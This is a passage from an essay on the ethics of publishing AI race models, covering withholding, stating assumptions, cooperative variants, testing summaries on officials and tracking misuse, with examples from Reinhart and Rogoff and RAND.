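Wishful modelling is objectionable in large part because it is secret. Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, argues that some models can legitimately aim to change the world. His example is mechanism design, the branch of economics behind spectrum auctions. Governments openly hire economists to design rules that will produce a certain result. A researcher who openly proposes rules for an AI treaty is in a similar position, whereas one who adjusts the payoffs in a supposedly neutral forecast conceals the aim.

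### What authors can do

The most drastic remedy is to withhold the model. Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it, but he still co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, which models an AI race.

Withholding works best when the information is hard to rediscover, such as a method for making a pathogen. The central ideas of a race model are easy to rediscover, because any student of game theory can write down a prisoner's dilemma and label the players America and China. The philosopher Karl Popper argued, and van Basshuysen repeats, that if one researcher withholds a prediction, someone else can make it and cause the effects the first wanted to avoid. There is a stronger case for withholding specific facts in a model, such as how close a particular company is to a breakthrough or how a rival could sabotage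 its data centre.

A withheld model may also keep circulating among officials, where no outsider can find its mistakes. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90 per cent of national income grew more slowly, and politicians used the finding to justify austerity. In 2013 the graduate student Thomas Herndon and two colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other serious flaws in the study. This was too late to affect many of the austerity budgets, but if the study had been secret, the flaws might never have been found. RAND's estimates of surviving bombers relied on secret forecasts that outsiders couldn't check, and, as we saw, the errors lasted a long time.

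Authors can instead say prominently which assumptions produce the race. Katzke and Futerman do this well in the abstract of *The Manhattan Trap*, which states their assumptions as well as their conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues could have added to their abstract that teams sometimes take full precautions if their enmity is only moderate. Readers would then ask how hostile the rivals are, when they might otherwise learn only that races are dangerous and assume the worst.

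An author can go further and publish a cooperative variant beside the competitive model, without claiming that cooperation is likely. She can change one payoff, show that the race stops, and explain what would have to happen in the world for that payoff to change. For the stag hunt, the variant might show how much confidence inspections would need to provide. This is more useful to a negotiator than a bare prediction of racing. But if the variant needs a wildly implausible payoff, she should say so, or it becomes wishful modelling again.

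Most readers will see neither version of the mathematics, so authors should write the policy summary themselves before a journalist or lobbyist does. They may be tempted to make it dramatic. The economist Diane Coyle, whom van Basshuysen quotes, says the public notices "confident statements of extreme views" more than careful analyses. Grace thought the distinction between racing and having a reason to race was too subtle for people to remember, so she looked for an image as vivid as a race that preserved the distinction, and chose the Trojan horse.

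Authors could test different summaries on officials before publishing them, just as researchers could test the word "race". If officials give much the same answers about the rival whichever summary they read, the authors can stop worrying about the wording. If the answers differ a lot, the authors have measured a danger that people now have to guess at. The test would be fairly cheap and would also provide evidence about whether race models change beliefs at all, which is one of the weakest points in the argument against publishing them.

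After publication, authors can track who uses the model and correct people who misuse it. They can find public uses by searching hearings, official plans and lobbyists' submissions. Private uses are harder to find, and even a complete list wouldn't show what would have happened without the paper. Van Basshuysen would measure a prediction's power by how far it shifts events from that baseline, but he admits that this will be difficult to estimate in practice.

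He holds authors responsible for the quality of their models and for avoiding seriously harmful effects that they can anticipate. They have much less control over how famous a model becomes, so he thinks universities, journals, the press and political institutions should share responsibility for that. An editor who asks for a more exciting title, or a think tank that sends officials only the most alarming chart, may do more to spread the idea of a race than the person who wrote the equations.
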